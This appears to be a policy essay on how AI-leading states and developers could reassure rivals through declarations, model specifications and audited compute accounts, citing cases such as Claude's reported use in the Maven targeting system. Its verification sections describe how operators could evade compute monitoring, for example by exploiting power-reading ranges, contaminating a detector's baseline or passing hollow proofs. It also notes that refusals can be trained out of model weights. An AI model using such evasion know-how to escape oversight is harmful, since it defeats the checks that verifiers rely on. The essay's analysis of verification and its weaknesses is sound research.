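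The cost of fighting now is just as uncertain. If an attack on a leading AI power risks nuclear retaliation, *c* could be far above 10, and the receiver would tolerate a great deal of suspicion before acting. But if a cyberattack on a data centre could end the sender's lead as surely as a war, *c* might be only 2. With exploitation back at 100, the receiver's limit would then drop to 2 per cent, and a gesture would have to be 21 times as likely to come from a benign sender. In practice, sabotage would probably delay a lead without ending it, which makes it less attractive than these figures suggest. Even so, a sender whose data centres are easy to sabotage needs much stronger evidence of good intentions than one whose rival can stop it only by going to war.

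## Declaring a policy

A declaration is the quickest way to answer a rival's suspicion. A president can make one in a speech, and a company can post one on its website within hours. Neither is credible unless breaking the promise would harm whoever made it, or the rival would notice a breach early enough to react.

### What a state can promise

A state could promise never to use AI for a first strike, which Patell and Guest define as a pre-emptive attack meant to prevent or severely limit retaliation. The attack need not be nuclear. An American president could put the promise in a national security memorandum, or the armed forces could write it into their standing rules of engagement. The Pentagon could also affirm that it would use any AI-derived weapons from its most secret programmes only against an aggressor. Patell and Guest warn that this could backfire, because a rival might conclude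 that such weapons were coming.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr (2026) proposes a different kind of promise, in which the United States and China formally commit not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. Mazarr is responding to "mutual assured AI malfunction", a strategy in which each state threatens to sabotage any rival that makes a bid for AI dominance. Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, and sees such promises as a base for further measures.

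A no-sabotage pledge would be weak evidence of why the state that made it was training AI. The leader in a race has the least reason to attack the runner-up's data centres, so a leader with a strategic aim could make the pledge and give up almost nothing. A pledge from the state that was behind would be stronger evidence. But Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so as far as open attack goes, both would be renouncing an option they barely have. Mazarr's wider strategy also includes hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure. That makes sense as a defence against sabotage, but it would make any declaration about what happens inside that infrastructure harder to check.

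A government could also promise that its leader will not act alone. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often ordered limited strikes on their own authority. They have reported to Congress within 48 hours and relied on a 60-day limit in the War Powers Resolution. Patell and Guest suggest a law that would require the president to consult Congress before using force against a foreign state or, more ambitiously, to get its consent.

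The wording of such a law would matter a great deal. A 2014 bill, which Congress never passed, would have required consultation before a "significant armed conflict", defined as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might fall outside that definition, because it could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. Covert action is another gap. Presidents must normally notify the congressional intelligence committees before a covert operation begins, but in "extraordinary circumstances" they can tell only eight senior members of Congress. They can renew that restriction after 180 days. If they give no prior notice, they need only inform the committees "in a timely fashion". Patell and Guest propose replacing that phrase with a fixed deadline and removing the 180-day exception.

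Even a well-drafted law would reassure a rival only if Congress were less aggressive than the president. A similar Chinese law would add very little reassurance, since the Communist Party controls the legislature.

### What a developer can promise

A developer can publish rules on how customers may use its models. It can also add a commitment to its model specification, the document that describes how a model should behave. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other states' sovereignty into these specifications, so that a model would refuse to help its own government subjugate another country. The United States has already endorsed this principle in the UN Charter.

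Outsiders can test part of this promise. A Chinese analyst with an ordinary account could ask an American model to plan how to disable a foreign government and see whether it refused. But a refusal shows only how the public version behaves. Training does not reliably make models follow their developers' specifications, and anyone who holds the weights can cheaply train the refusals away. A defence ministry might also run a copy with different rules on a network that foreigners cannot reach.

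Patell and Guest therefore propose a public process for changing the specification, audits whenever someone removes a safeguard, and strict limits on who can use the versions without that safeguard. These steps would make a quiet reversal more awkward for a government that had adopted them, but would not prevent one.

### Choosing the words

It is hard to show that a government has broken a broad promise, such as not to use AI to dominate other countries, because almost any later act will be open to argument. A single document could disprove a much narrower declaration, such as that no ministry holds the weights of a particular model. But the government could keep its word and still do what its rival fears, for example by giving the armed forces the next model.

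The drafter also has to choose whether to promise conduct, such as "We will not test this weapon," or describe a motive, such as "We seek no strategic advantage." A test either happens or does not, but outsiders cannot inspect a motive, and the next leader may not share it.

The third choice is who can withdraw the promise, and how quickly. A president can usually revoke a predecessor's policy with a signature, while repealing a statute takes a public vote in the legislature. A company can rewrite its terms overnight unless it has bound itself to give notice. A six-month notice period would give a rival time to prepare for an open change of policy, but would not protect it against a sender that intended to break the promise secretly.

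A promise can also weaken over time even if nobody withdraws it. RUSI's *Reassurance in the Age of AI* argues that as AI speeds up government decisions, earlier reassurances could quickly become obsolete and leaders will have to renew them more often.

### Why voters might make words expensive

A public promise can carry a contingent cost called an audience cost, which is the political damage a leader suffers for breaking it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore lists unilateral statements of AI policy among the ways a government can tie its own hands.

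Most research on audience costs concerns threats that leaders fail to carry out. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) also tested a case closer to reassurance, in which a leader promises to stay out of a conflict and then intervenes. They gave 2,226 Americans, recruited online, a story in which one country invades its neighbour. In some versions the US president threatens to intervene, and in others the president promises to stay out. The president then either sends troops or does not.

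Fifty-three per cent of respondents approved when the president sent troops after threatening to, compared with 41 per cent when the president sent them after promising to stay out. Breaking the promise therefore lowered approval by 12 points, while not carrying out a threat lowered it by 22. Levy and colleagues suggest that respondents may have understood the promise to mean that the country would stay out "at this time", which is a good reason to word such promises precisely.

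Even the 12-point penalty depended on the president offering no excuse. When respondents read that the president had received new information and that military experts now favoured intervention, approval rose to 51 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from approval of a president who had carried out a threat. A leader about to exploit an AI advantage would surely claim to have new intelligence about the rival. The penalty may not exist at all. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) repeated the experiment in the summer of 2021 and found respondents no less supportive of a leader who went to war after promising not to.

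These scenarios also favor the theory more than the AI case would. The president promised to stay out of someone else's war and was speaking at least partly to Americans. Patell and Guest doubt that voters would want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States gained from it.

The Libyan case supports their doubt. Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear programme in 2003 only after asking more than once for a promise that Washington would not try to topple his government, and getting it. Eight years later, under a different president, American forces joined the military intervention against him. It is arguable whether this broke the earlier assurance. But voters re-elected President Obama the following year, and few observers thought the disarmament bargain mattered much in the campaign.

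An audience cost can reassure the receiver only if the receiver also expects it. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, tested whether 1,404 Americans expected foreign leaders to face such costs. They read about a leader who either threatened a US base and then did nothing, or made no threat. They expected the leader's approval at home to be 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat than after no threat. The expected drop was about the same for a dictator (30.0 points) as for an elected leader (27.1). This suggests that an autocracy's public commitments may not be at the disadvantage that theorists have assumed, at least in the eyes of the American public. However, the experiment was about threats, and nobody has shown that people expect a similar penalty for broken reassurances.

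### What foreign audiences believe

Other governments can also punish a broken promise by refusing to believe the next one. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, studied what makes an assurance believable. In March 2018 they asked a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans to imagine a crisis in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkakus, and says it looks forward to peaceful relations afterwards.

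The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept to an earlier deal with Vietnam to divide another island chain or had pressed for more. Respondents then estimated, on a five-point scale, how likely China was to go on challenging the US military presence even if Washington conceded the islands.

Chinese superiority reduced belief in China's assurance by 0.18 points, and a record of restraint raised it by 0.34. The record also made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist the demand. The researchers found no interaction between the two effects, so the record helped a strong China about as much as a weak one.

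The result about power is a problem for whichever state leads in AI, because its promises become less believable as its lead grows. In this experiment a good record more than made up for the difference in power, but that difference was regional superiority between two nuclear states. The same record might not offset a decisive strategic advantage. Both effects were small, and together they explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

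The result is also hard to interpret because the China that broke its deal with Vietnam had behaved more aggressively too, so respondents may have reacted to the aggression rather than the broken promise. A later experiment separated the two by keeping the behaviour the same and varying whether it broke a promise. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half of them also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace.

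| Effect of learning about the earlier promise | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the country's future commitments (four-point scale) | down 0.40 | down 0.16 |
| Share of respondents likely to believe them | down 18 percentage points | down 5 points, not statistically significant |

A broken promise thus reduced the credibility of China, the rival, by more than twice as much as that of Japan, the ally. On other measures, such as trust in the government and willingness to work with it, most effects were too weak to detect, and China fared no worse than Japan. People may therefore still be willing to deal with a country they have stopped believing.

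If the pattern holds elsewhere, it would make reassurance between the United States and China harder. An American government that broke a promise to Beijing would lose more credibility there than among the allies whose cooperation it values more. All these experiments used ordinary Americans, who may judge credibility differently from the officials in China who would assess a real declaration. Cebul and colleagues expect officials to react in the same direction as the public, though perhaps more or less strongly.

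### Two promises about weapons

In April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer destroy satellites in tests of missiles launched from the ground, sea or air. Five months earlier a Russian test had broken up an old Soviet satellite and left more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. Breaking the American pledge would produce similar debris, which radars in many countries would detect and which might stay in orbit for years.

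That makes it about as checkable as a unilateral promise can be, but it is also very narrow. The United States kept the right to own such missiles, to test them without hitting anything, and to develop other ways of disabling satellites. It had already shown in 2008 that it could shoot down a satellite, so it could have made the same promise and lost little even if it had aggressive plans in space. That December, 155 states in the UN General Assembly voted for a resolution calling on other countries to make the same pledge. Russia and China voted against it, objecting that the pledge did not restrict the weapons themselves. The pledge persuaded outsiders that the tests would stop, but America's main rivals still doubted that its intentions were harmless.

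Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances". Nobody can verify in advance that China will keep this promise, because the absence of a nuclear attack so far is also consistent with a plan to strike first in a future crisis. The only conclusive proof of a breach would be a first strike, which would come too late for the proof to be useful.

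Foreign analysts have therefore looked at China's forces for evidence that it means what it says. For decades China had a small arsenal and was thought to store most warheads apart from their missiles. Such a force is poorly suited to a surprise attack, which made the promise easier to believe. More recently China has built hundreds of new missile silos and enlarged its arsenal, and American officials have become more doubtful, although the wording of the promise has not changed. The expansion may only be meant to ensure that some weapons survive an American strike, but it still reduced analysts' confidence in the promise because they had based that confidence on China's forces.

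Most of the promises a sender could make about AI are closer to the nuclear pledge than to the one about satellites.

| Declaration | How outsiders would learn of a breach | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| No destructive anti-satellite missile tests | Debris, within hours | The president |
| No first use of nuclear weapons | The attack itself | China's leadership |
| No attack on a rival's AI projects | At once if by bombing; perhaps never if by cyber sabotage | The government |
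| No AI-enabled first strike | The attack itself | The government |
| Legislative consent before using force | Absence of a vote, unless the operation is covert | The legislature |
| No military use of a model | Leaks or official disclosure | The developer |
| A model that respects sovereignty | Tests of the public version only | The developer |

### How company rules have changed

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "military and warfare" uses by name. The company then removed the phrase but kept a ban on using its models to develop or use weapons. OpenAI explained that some national security work was compatible with its mission. Journalists drew attention to the removal.

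Google's rule lasted longer. The company was an early partner in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to bring AI to the armed forces, but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* That year it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. In February 2025 it deleted the list of applications it would not pursue, and its executives wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. Both companies have since agreed to supply their technology for classified Pentagon networks, according to CSIS.

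A rival that had relied on either rule would have had little time to adjust. But both companies changed their rules in public, so an attentive foreign government learned that the restriction was gone. It could not have learned this from a company that never had such a rule. It learned much less about the reason for the change, because a firm with no strategic aim might also drop the rule if the contracts were lucrative or its competitors had already taken them.

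### What the two governments have been saying

Foreign officials will also weigh a company's assurance against its government's statements. In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and that July the administration called its AI action plan "Winning the Race". A foreign official who has read the order will not easily accept that American training runs have nothing to do with power, even though dominance can mean market share and the order named economic competitiveness alongside national security.

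The Chinese government uses gentler language when it addresses foreigners. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, it urged states to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage". At the Communist Party's congress the following year, Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat capabilities. An American analyst could reasonably dismiss the position paper as empty talk and treat Xi's statement as a plan.

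Patell and Guest think that officials who consistently emphasised goals such as eradicating disease would provide some evidence of their intentions, though it would be noisy. CSET likewise expects AI commitments to be more credible when public and private leaders send compatible messages. At present, their messages often conflict. Mazarr reports that most accounts of official thinking in China find no expectation of an imminent and profound strategic disadvantage, so the damage may be limited so far.

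### Claude in the Maven targeting system

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 showed that a developer's rules may do little to reassure the country being attacked. The US military used the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS estimates that this was ten times what was possible before the system existed. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar signals and other intelligence on one screen, where an officer can select a target, compare the available weapons and order the strike.

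Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose commercial model, supplied the system's language abilities. Palantir had announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that with the model in place, commanders could generate lists of targets by type, rank them by importance and revise them after each round of damage reports. Most details of Claude's role in this war come from press reports. One of these, a Washington Post account carried by the Pakistani newspaper The News, relied on three people familiar with the system.

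According to Klare, one of the first day's strikes hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. US officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably human error, since intelligence maps did not show that a former military building had become a school. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part Claude had played, if any. Amodei added that the use had not violated company policy, because a human makes the final decision.

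That answer may well be correct. Anthropic had never promised to stay out of military work. Its terms ruled out fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance, limits that later led to a dispute with the Pentagon. A foreign government that read those terms before the war would have found nothing to stop the US military from using Claude to help choose targets on its territory. Amodei's uncertainty is the more serious obstacle to reassurance. If the head of the company does not know how the armed forces used its model in a particular strike, the company cannot vouch for that use.

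Anthropic can see much more on its own commercial service. In September 2026 it said it had disrupted an Iran-linked user who was using Claude to track US naval forces, compile targeting material and research weaknesses in shipboard systems (Schuler, 2026, *Anthropic Says Iran-Linked Actor Used Claude to Compile U.S. Navy Targeting Data*). Few Americans would want it to do otherwise, but from Tehran the company appeared to stop one side from using its model for targeting while the other side used it for that purpose.

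On 24 November Iran's ambassador, Gholamhossein Darzi, named Maven and Claude at the UN Security Council and said that private companies' involvement could not shield the United States from accountability, according to International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026). He also said that technology must serve only peaceful purposes, not domination or violations of sovereignty, according to Iranian state media outlet PressTV's *Iran warns against weaponization of AI* (2026). Iran was at war with the United States and had every reason to use the harshest description it could. But a commercial product had become part of a targeting system within about sixteen months, and governments that don't share Iran's motives can draw the same conclusion.

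A single developer also could not have prevented this by refusing. Fortune (2026) reported that when the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI quickly signed its own agreement and xAI agreed to provide its Grok model for classified systems. One company's declaration limits what the state can do only if the other companies make the same declaration.

### When nobody can see the conduct

A promise is weaker if it can be broken in secret. Suppose that secretly giving a model to the armed forces is worth 20 to a strategic sender, on the scale used earlier, where it would lose 10 from a war now. If outsiders were certain to find out, a penalty of 20 would be enough to deter it. If they had only a one in ten chance of finding out, the penalty would have to be 200, which is four times what dominance was worth to the sender in that example and far more than any plausible loss of votes or reputation.

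The chance that a breach will be discovered is rarely zero. Journalists learned of Claude's role in Maven even though the system runs on classified networks. Other breaches may be much easier to hide, because tens of thousands of people use Maven, while a handful of engineers could hand over a set of weights. A precise public promise makes discovery a little more likely, because it tells employees and legislators what would count as a breach. An engineer who sees a forbidden transfer has something definite to report, which would not be true if the company had only promised to act responsibly.

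A developer's refusal to ban military use is weak evidence of a strategic aim, because so many of its competitors also work with the Pentagon. A developer that adopted a ban now would stand out, mainly because it would have to turn down Pentagon contracts.

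## Publishing how computing power is used

A promise about computing power can include numbers, which should make it easier to check than a promise about motives. In July 2023 OpenAI promised that, over the next four years, it would devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured so far to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Less than a year later, both leaders of the team responsible had left and the company had dissolved the team. Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Staff had never known whether the promise meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year, or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) cite that reporting in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* as evidence that leading AI companies have sometimes fallen short of their commitments to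 invest in safety.

Outsiders could not settle the matter, because OpenAI did not publish how much compute the team received. The words "secured to date" also left the promise open to very different readings. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since put its total capacity at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and an estimated 1.9 gigawatts two years later. If the promise covered a fifth of about 0.2 gigawatts, OpenAI could have kept it by giving safety research only about 2 per cent of the capacity it had by the end of 2025.

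### What a compute account contains

A compute account is a regular public statement of how much compute a developer had and what it used it for. It would list the developer's sites, the number and type of chips at each, and the share of the year's compute that went to each of a few uses. In this invented example, the developer declares 100 units, so each unit is 1 per cent of its compute for the year.

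| Use | Units | What the definition has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 45 | Whether to count cloud partners' chips that run the developer's models |
| Experiments | 30 | Where to put failed runs, artificial training data and models that never reach the public |
| Flagship training | 15 | Whether later fine-tuning belongs here or under experiments |
| Safety work | 5 | Whether to count tests that any careful company would run on its product |
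| Government work | 5 | Whether to count contractors, and officials with ordinary accounts |

The total also needs a definition. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) distinguishes the computational work a customer does over a period from the capacity available at a given moment. Baker and colleagues report that AI chips may run at anything from under 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of their theoretical speed, so the two can differ enormously. Chips also vary in computing power, so Epoch AI converts them all into equivalents of one widely used chip, Nvidia's H100, by comparing their theoretical speeds.

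The largest disagreement is over whether to count the chips that cloud partners use to run a developer's models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models, and Anthropic pays for the chips involved and records all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20 per cent of the revenue from similar Microsoft products and did not pay for the compute. Epoch AI estimates that including or excluding such chips may change a developer's compute total by 10 to 25 per cent. Two companies reporting honestly could therefore publish totals that differ by more than the compute used to train a flagship model.

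An auditor could start with ordinary business records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes audits of cloud companies based on records of which customer used which machines, billing data and, where available, power readings. Cloud companies already collect most of this for commercial reasons, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, an auditor could compare the two developers' records with those of the cloud companies they rent from. A foreign rival might still suspect that the developer, the cloud company and the auditor would all lie if their common government told them to.

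### What is already public

Developers rarely disclose how they divide their compute. The best figures so far come from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) takes each company's research spending from these documents and estimates the cost of training its released models from the number of operations, the speed of the chips and the price of renting them.

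| Developer | Period | Spending on research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The companies spent the rest on experiments, artificial training data, models they never released and other research. The shares are rough. MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent without its video models, whose training costs are especially uncertain. The table also measures spending, and a dollar usually buys less computation in experiments than in a final run.

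Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic come from press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, and from a reported profit margin that implies it spent another $2.7 billion on serving customers. The split is about 60 to 40. Spending has since grown quickly, to nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

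Outsiders can estimate a company's total computing power more easily than how the company divides it among uses. Epoch AI converted OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts into about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate estimate based on the company's cloud bills gave 1.64 million. Epoch AI can narrow Google DeepMind's figure only to between about 1 and 2.5 million, because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between its AI laboratory, cloud customers and other businesses.

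AI laws have done little to make public how computing power is used. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but the reports went to the government, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record the computation used in training and show the record to regulators on request. Neither gave foreign governments a public breakdown of who used the chips and for what.

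Accounts from the leading laboratories would also leave out most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the five largest developers together probably used less than half of the chips in operation at the end of 2025, so even fully honest accounts from them could not rule out a hidden project elsewhere.

### Three missing units

Suppose auditors can confirm the invented developer's total only to within 3 units. The developer could then have used 103 units and declared 100. The undeclared 3 units would equal a fifth of the flagship run and more than half of the declared government work.

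The same margin would be large in absolute terms at a real company. Three per cent of Anthropic's 2025 compute bill is about $200 million, more than MiniMax spent on research compute in a year. A rival might accept the margin if it is worried about a secret second flagship model, because 3 units would not be enough to train one. But it should not accept the margin if it is worried about a military version of the existing flagship, because fine-tuning a finished model takes far less compute than training it.

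Without an audit, the margin would be much wider. Epoch AI's range for OpenAI is from 28 per cent below its central estimate to 26 per cent above. If outsiders could estimate the invented developer's total no more precisely than that, the developer could conceal more than one and a half flagship runs.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) concludes from the history of nuclear verification that how much uncertainty is acceptable depends on politics as well as measurement. Engineers can work out what their instruments would miss, but governments decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate, and opponents of an arrangement can treat any possible evasion as proof that it is worthless.

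### How auditors could narrow the gap

Baker and colleagues survey the methods that could support a compute account, and so does *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025). Both groups were thinking of agreements between states, but a sender could adopt parts of most of these methods alone.

| Method | What it could show | What a sender could do alone | State of development |
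|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | How many chips are at each declared site | Publish delivery records and let an auditor count | Ordinary audit work |
| Power measurement | Roughly how much work the chips did, and of what kind | Install meters and release the readings | Tests on individual chips |
| Network taps | Whether declared work matches the data entering and leaving | Publish digital fingerprints of the traffic | Detailed designs |
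| Attestation | Which code and data produced a model | Switch on features that some chips already have | On sale, but with security flaws |
| Cryptographic proof | That a declared computation ran correctly | Publish proofs for selected work | Research |
| Staff reports | False statements of any kind | Protect and reward whistleblowers | Ready now |

Measuring power gives only a rough check on a declared total of computing work. Every operation uses energy, but the amount varies with the numbers being multiplied, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Suppose a machine can do 100 units of work and its operator declares 50. The auditor knows only that each declared unit should use between 1.0 and 1.2 units of energy, and so would accept any total from 50 to 60. If the operator runs the declared work at 1.0, up to 10 units of energy are left for hidden work.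 If hidden work uses 0.8 per unit, the operator can do 12.5 units of it undetected.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) turned this reasoning into a formula that also accounts for the time left free on the machine and for uncertainty about cooling and other overheads. They then measured the energy ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, the readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed one because capacity is defined for the declared number format, and hidden work may use a format that runs twice as fast. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use could hide work equal to at least 0.41 of capacity.

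Extra restrictions lower the limit a great deal. It falls if, for example, the verifier can rerun the declared work under the same observed conditions, and with all the restrictions that Kimpson and colleagues considered it reaches 0.059. On a machine with a capacity of 100 units, that still leaves room for 5.9 hidden units, or about two-fifths of the flagship run in the example. The 0.059 limit also assumes a perfect meter and proof from another source that the declared work took place. An auditor who promised a margin of 3 units would therefore need other evidence as well as power readings.

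Power readings are better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. Kimpson gave a detection program examples of only the permitted activities, running a finished model and sitting idle. The program then flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

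These results depend on an honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson mixed 18 windows of training into the 340 used to set the alarm threshold, the program no longer detected any of one kind of disguised training and gave no sign of a problem. A foreign government would therefore want to supervise the recording, which a sender cannot arrange alone. The experiment also used one chip and a very small model, and the operator did not adapt its disguises to the detector. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) addresses the harder task of detecting undeclared training from a meter on a whole facility, where the AI signal mixes with fixed overheads, interference and noise.

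Distinguishing training from other work would help an auditor check the flagship figure, but it would not help them tell the 45 units used for customers from the 5 used for government. Both sets of chips mostly run a finished model to answer requests, and they use electricity in the same way whether a request comes from an airline or an air force.

Network taps could provide more detail. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a device that sits on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It computes a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the data. The verifier receives only the hashes, but can later pick some at random and require the operator to produce the original data inside a secure facility, which checks the data without showing it to the verifier.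 If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing this.

The device is meant to stop an operator from smuggling out the results of hidden work, but it does not prevent the work itself. It also requires physical monitoring of the site, since one unwatched cable would defeat it. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. In the meantime, a developer could publish hashes of its own usage records every month without anyone's agreement. That would prevent the developer from rewriting the records after a dispute began, though not from falsifying them at the start.

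Attestation is a tamper-evident record of what a chip has done, signed by the chip. A developer could use it to show that a particular model came from particular code and data without revealing either. The UK AI Security Institute has used related features in a pilot with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests. Baker and colleagues doubt that today's versions would withstand an attack by a determined state. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these technologies. Manufacturers often cannot repair such flaws in finished chips, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A Chinese verifier would also have to trust a chip designed by an American company.

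Cryptographic proofs are meant to remove the need to trust the hardware. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation ran correctly without revealing its contents, but Kimpson and colleagues cite work showing that a "hollow" model can easily pass such tests of AI use. An auditor can instead rerun random segments of a training run and compare the results, although Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fake those too. Both techniques test only the work a developer has declared, so neither would detect the missing 3 units.

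Employees may be the most useful source for now. OpenAI's technical paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff, and any of them might notice if a published account did not match their work. A developer could let them check the relevant entries and report privately to the auditor. This would work less well with a small, loyal team, and Baker and colleagues expect it to become less effective as AI takes over more of the engineering.

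Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about what happens inside data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They thought engineers might build and deploy devices outside the chips within months, whereas new features inside chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's supply. Since then, researchers have mainly improved measurements and designs. The most ambitious schemes also need a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected, which no sender can provide alone. But a sender could build its equipment to a published design and invite experts to attack it, so that a rival could later adopt or inspect equipment that had already been tested.

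### What a perfect account would leave out

If all these methods worked and the invented account were exact, a rival would know that the developer used 15 units on a flagship model. The rival would still not know what the model was for, because the same training run can serve civilian and military uses.

The five units on the government line do not measure how much the armed forces gain, because the answers that help an officer choose a target may take very little compute. If the developer gives the ministry a copy of the weights, the ministry can run the model on its own chips, and that use will not appear in the developer's account. The labels on the other lines can also mislead. Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models, so an honest account might have listed that work under safety.

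A strategic sender whose plans relied on a general model could publish the same account of its computing use as a benign sender, and every figure could be true. But an account would expose a strategic sender that needed to train large, specifically military models on its declared chips.

The earlier example of a hundred senders, thirty of them strategic, gives a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose half of the strategic senders need a large military training programme and so cannot publish an honest account, while the other half and all seventy benign senders publish. Fifteen of the eighty-five published accounts then come from strategic senders, so the receiver's suspicion of a sender that publishes falls from 30 per cent to about 18. That would satisfy the sceptical receiver in the earlier example, who could tolerate 25 per cent, but not the one who could tolerate only 10.

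### Japan's plutonium declarations

Japan has long published a similar account of its plutonium, a more dangerous material. It has no nuclear weapons, but it has had plutonium separated from its spent reactor fuel, and the separated plutonium can be used in new fuel or in bombs. The government has published its holdings every year since 1994 and sends the figures to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to the industry body JAIF. The breakdown reproduced in CNIC's *Separated Plutonium Holdings and Breakdowns at Reactor Facilities, etc* (2025) lists the holdings of individual companies and facilities to the kilogram. The Cabinet Office's *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026) emphasises that all nuclear material in Japan is also subject to IAEA safeguards.

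Japan's declarations make it easy to compare its policy with its conduct. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) upholds the principle of having no plutonium without a specific purpose, and in 2018 it announced a policy of reducing the stockpile. Yet the stockpile fell by only 0.1 tonnes in 2024, to 44.4 tonnes, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Status of plutonium management in Japan in 2024* (2025). It did not change in 2025, when Japanese power stations loaded no new plutonium fuel. JAIF reports that about 34.5 tonnes is in Britain and France and 9.9 tonnes is in Japan.

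China's military press has not treated this openness as reassuring. PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, pointed to the 44.4 tonnes of plutonium and accused Japan of cultivating its defence industry "under the cover of civilian technology", according to EurAsian Times (2026). The newspaper has reasons to portray Japan as a threat, so the article is weak evidence of what Chinese officials privately believe. Those officials might also be more suspicious if Japan published nothing. But the newspaper's complaint is about what Japan could do with the plutonium, and a more precise figure would not settle that.

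Definitions have caused trouble even in plutonium accounting. In 2014 Japanese media revealed that two of Japan's annual declarations had left out about 640 kilograms of plutonium. It was in unused fuel that operators had loaded into a reactor that then stayed shut, and officials explained that fuel inside a reactor did not count. A suspicious government can mistake an innocent gap in the rules for concealment, and an account of computing use would have many more borderline cases.

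### What an account gives away

A compute account also gives a rival information that it would otherwise have to get by spying. Daley warns that even a series of summary figures could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of when chips were available or out of service could show how reliable a country's computing base is. Combined with satellite images and data on hiring and supply chains, they could also reveal when the next model is due and how quickly the state could mobilise compute in a crisis.

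How much an account reveals depends heavily on the reporting period. If the invented developer trained its flagship in ten weeks, the run would occupy nearly four-fifths of its chips then. Weekly accounts would show competitors when the run began and ended, while a yearly account would show only the 15 units. The developer could also protect itself by rounding the figures and publishing them six months late, but then a rival might learn of a sudden military programme only after the model was finished. Daley adds that a government can store whatever it receives and analyse it years later with better AI.

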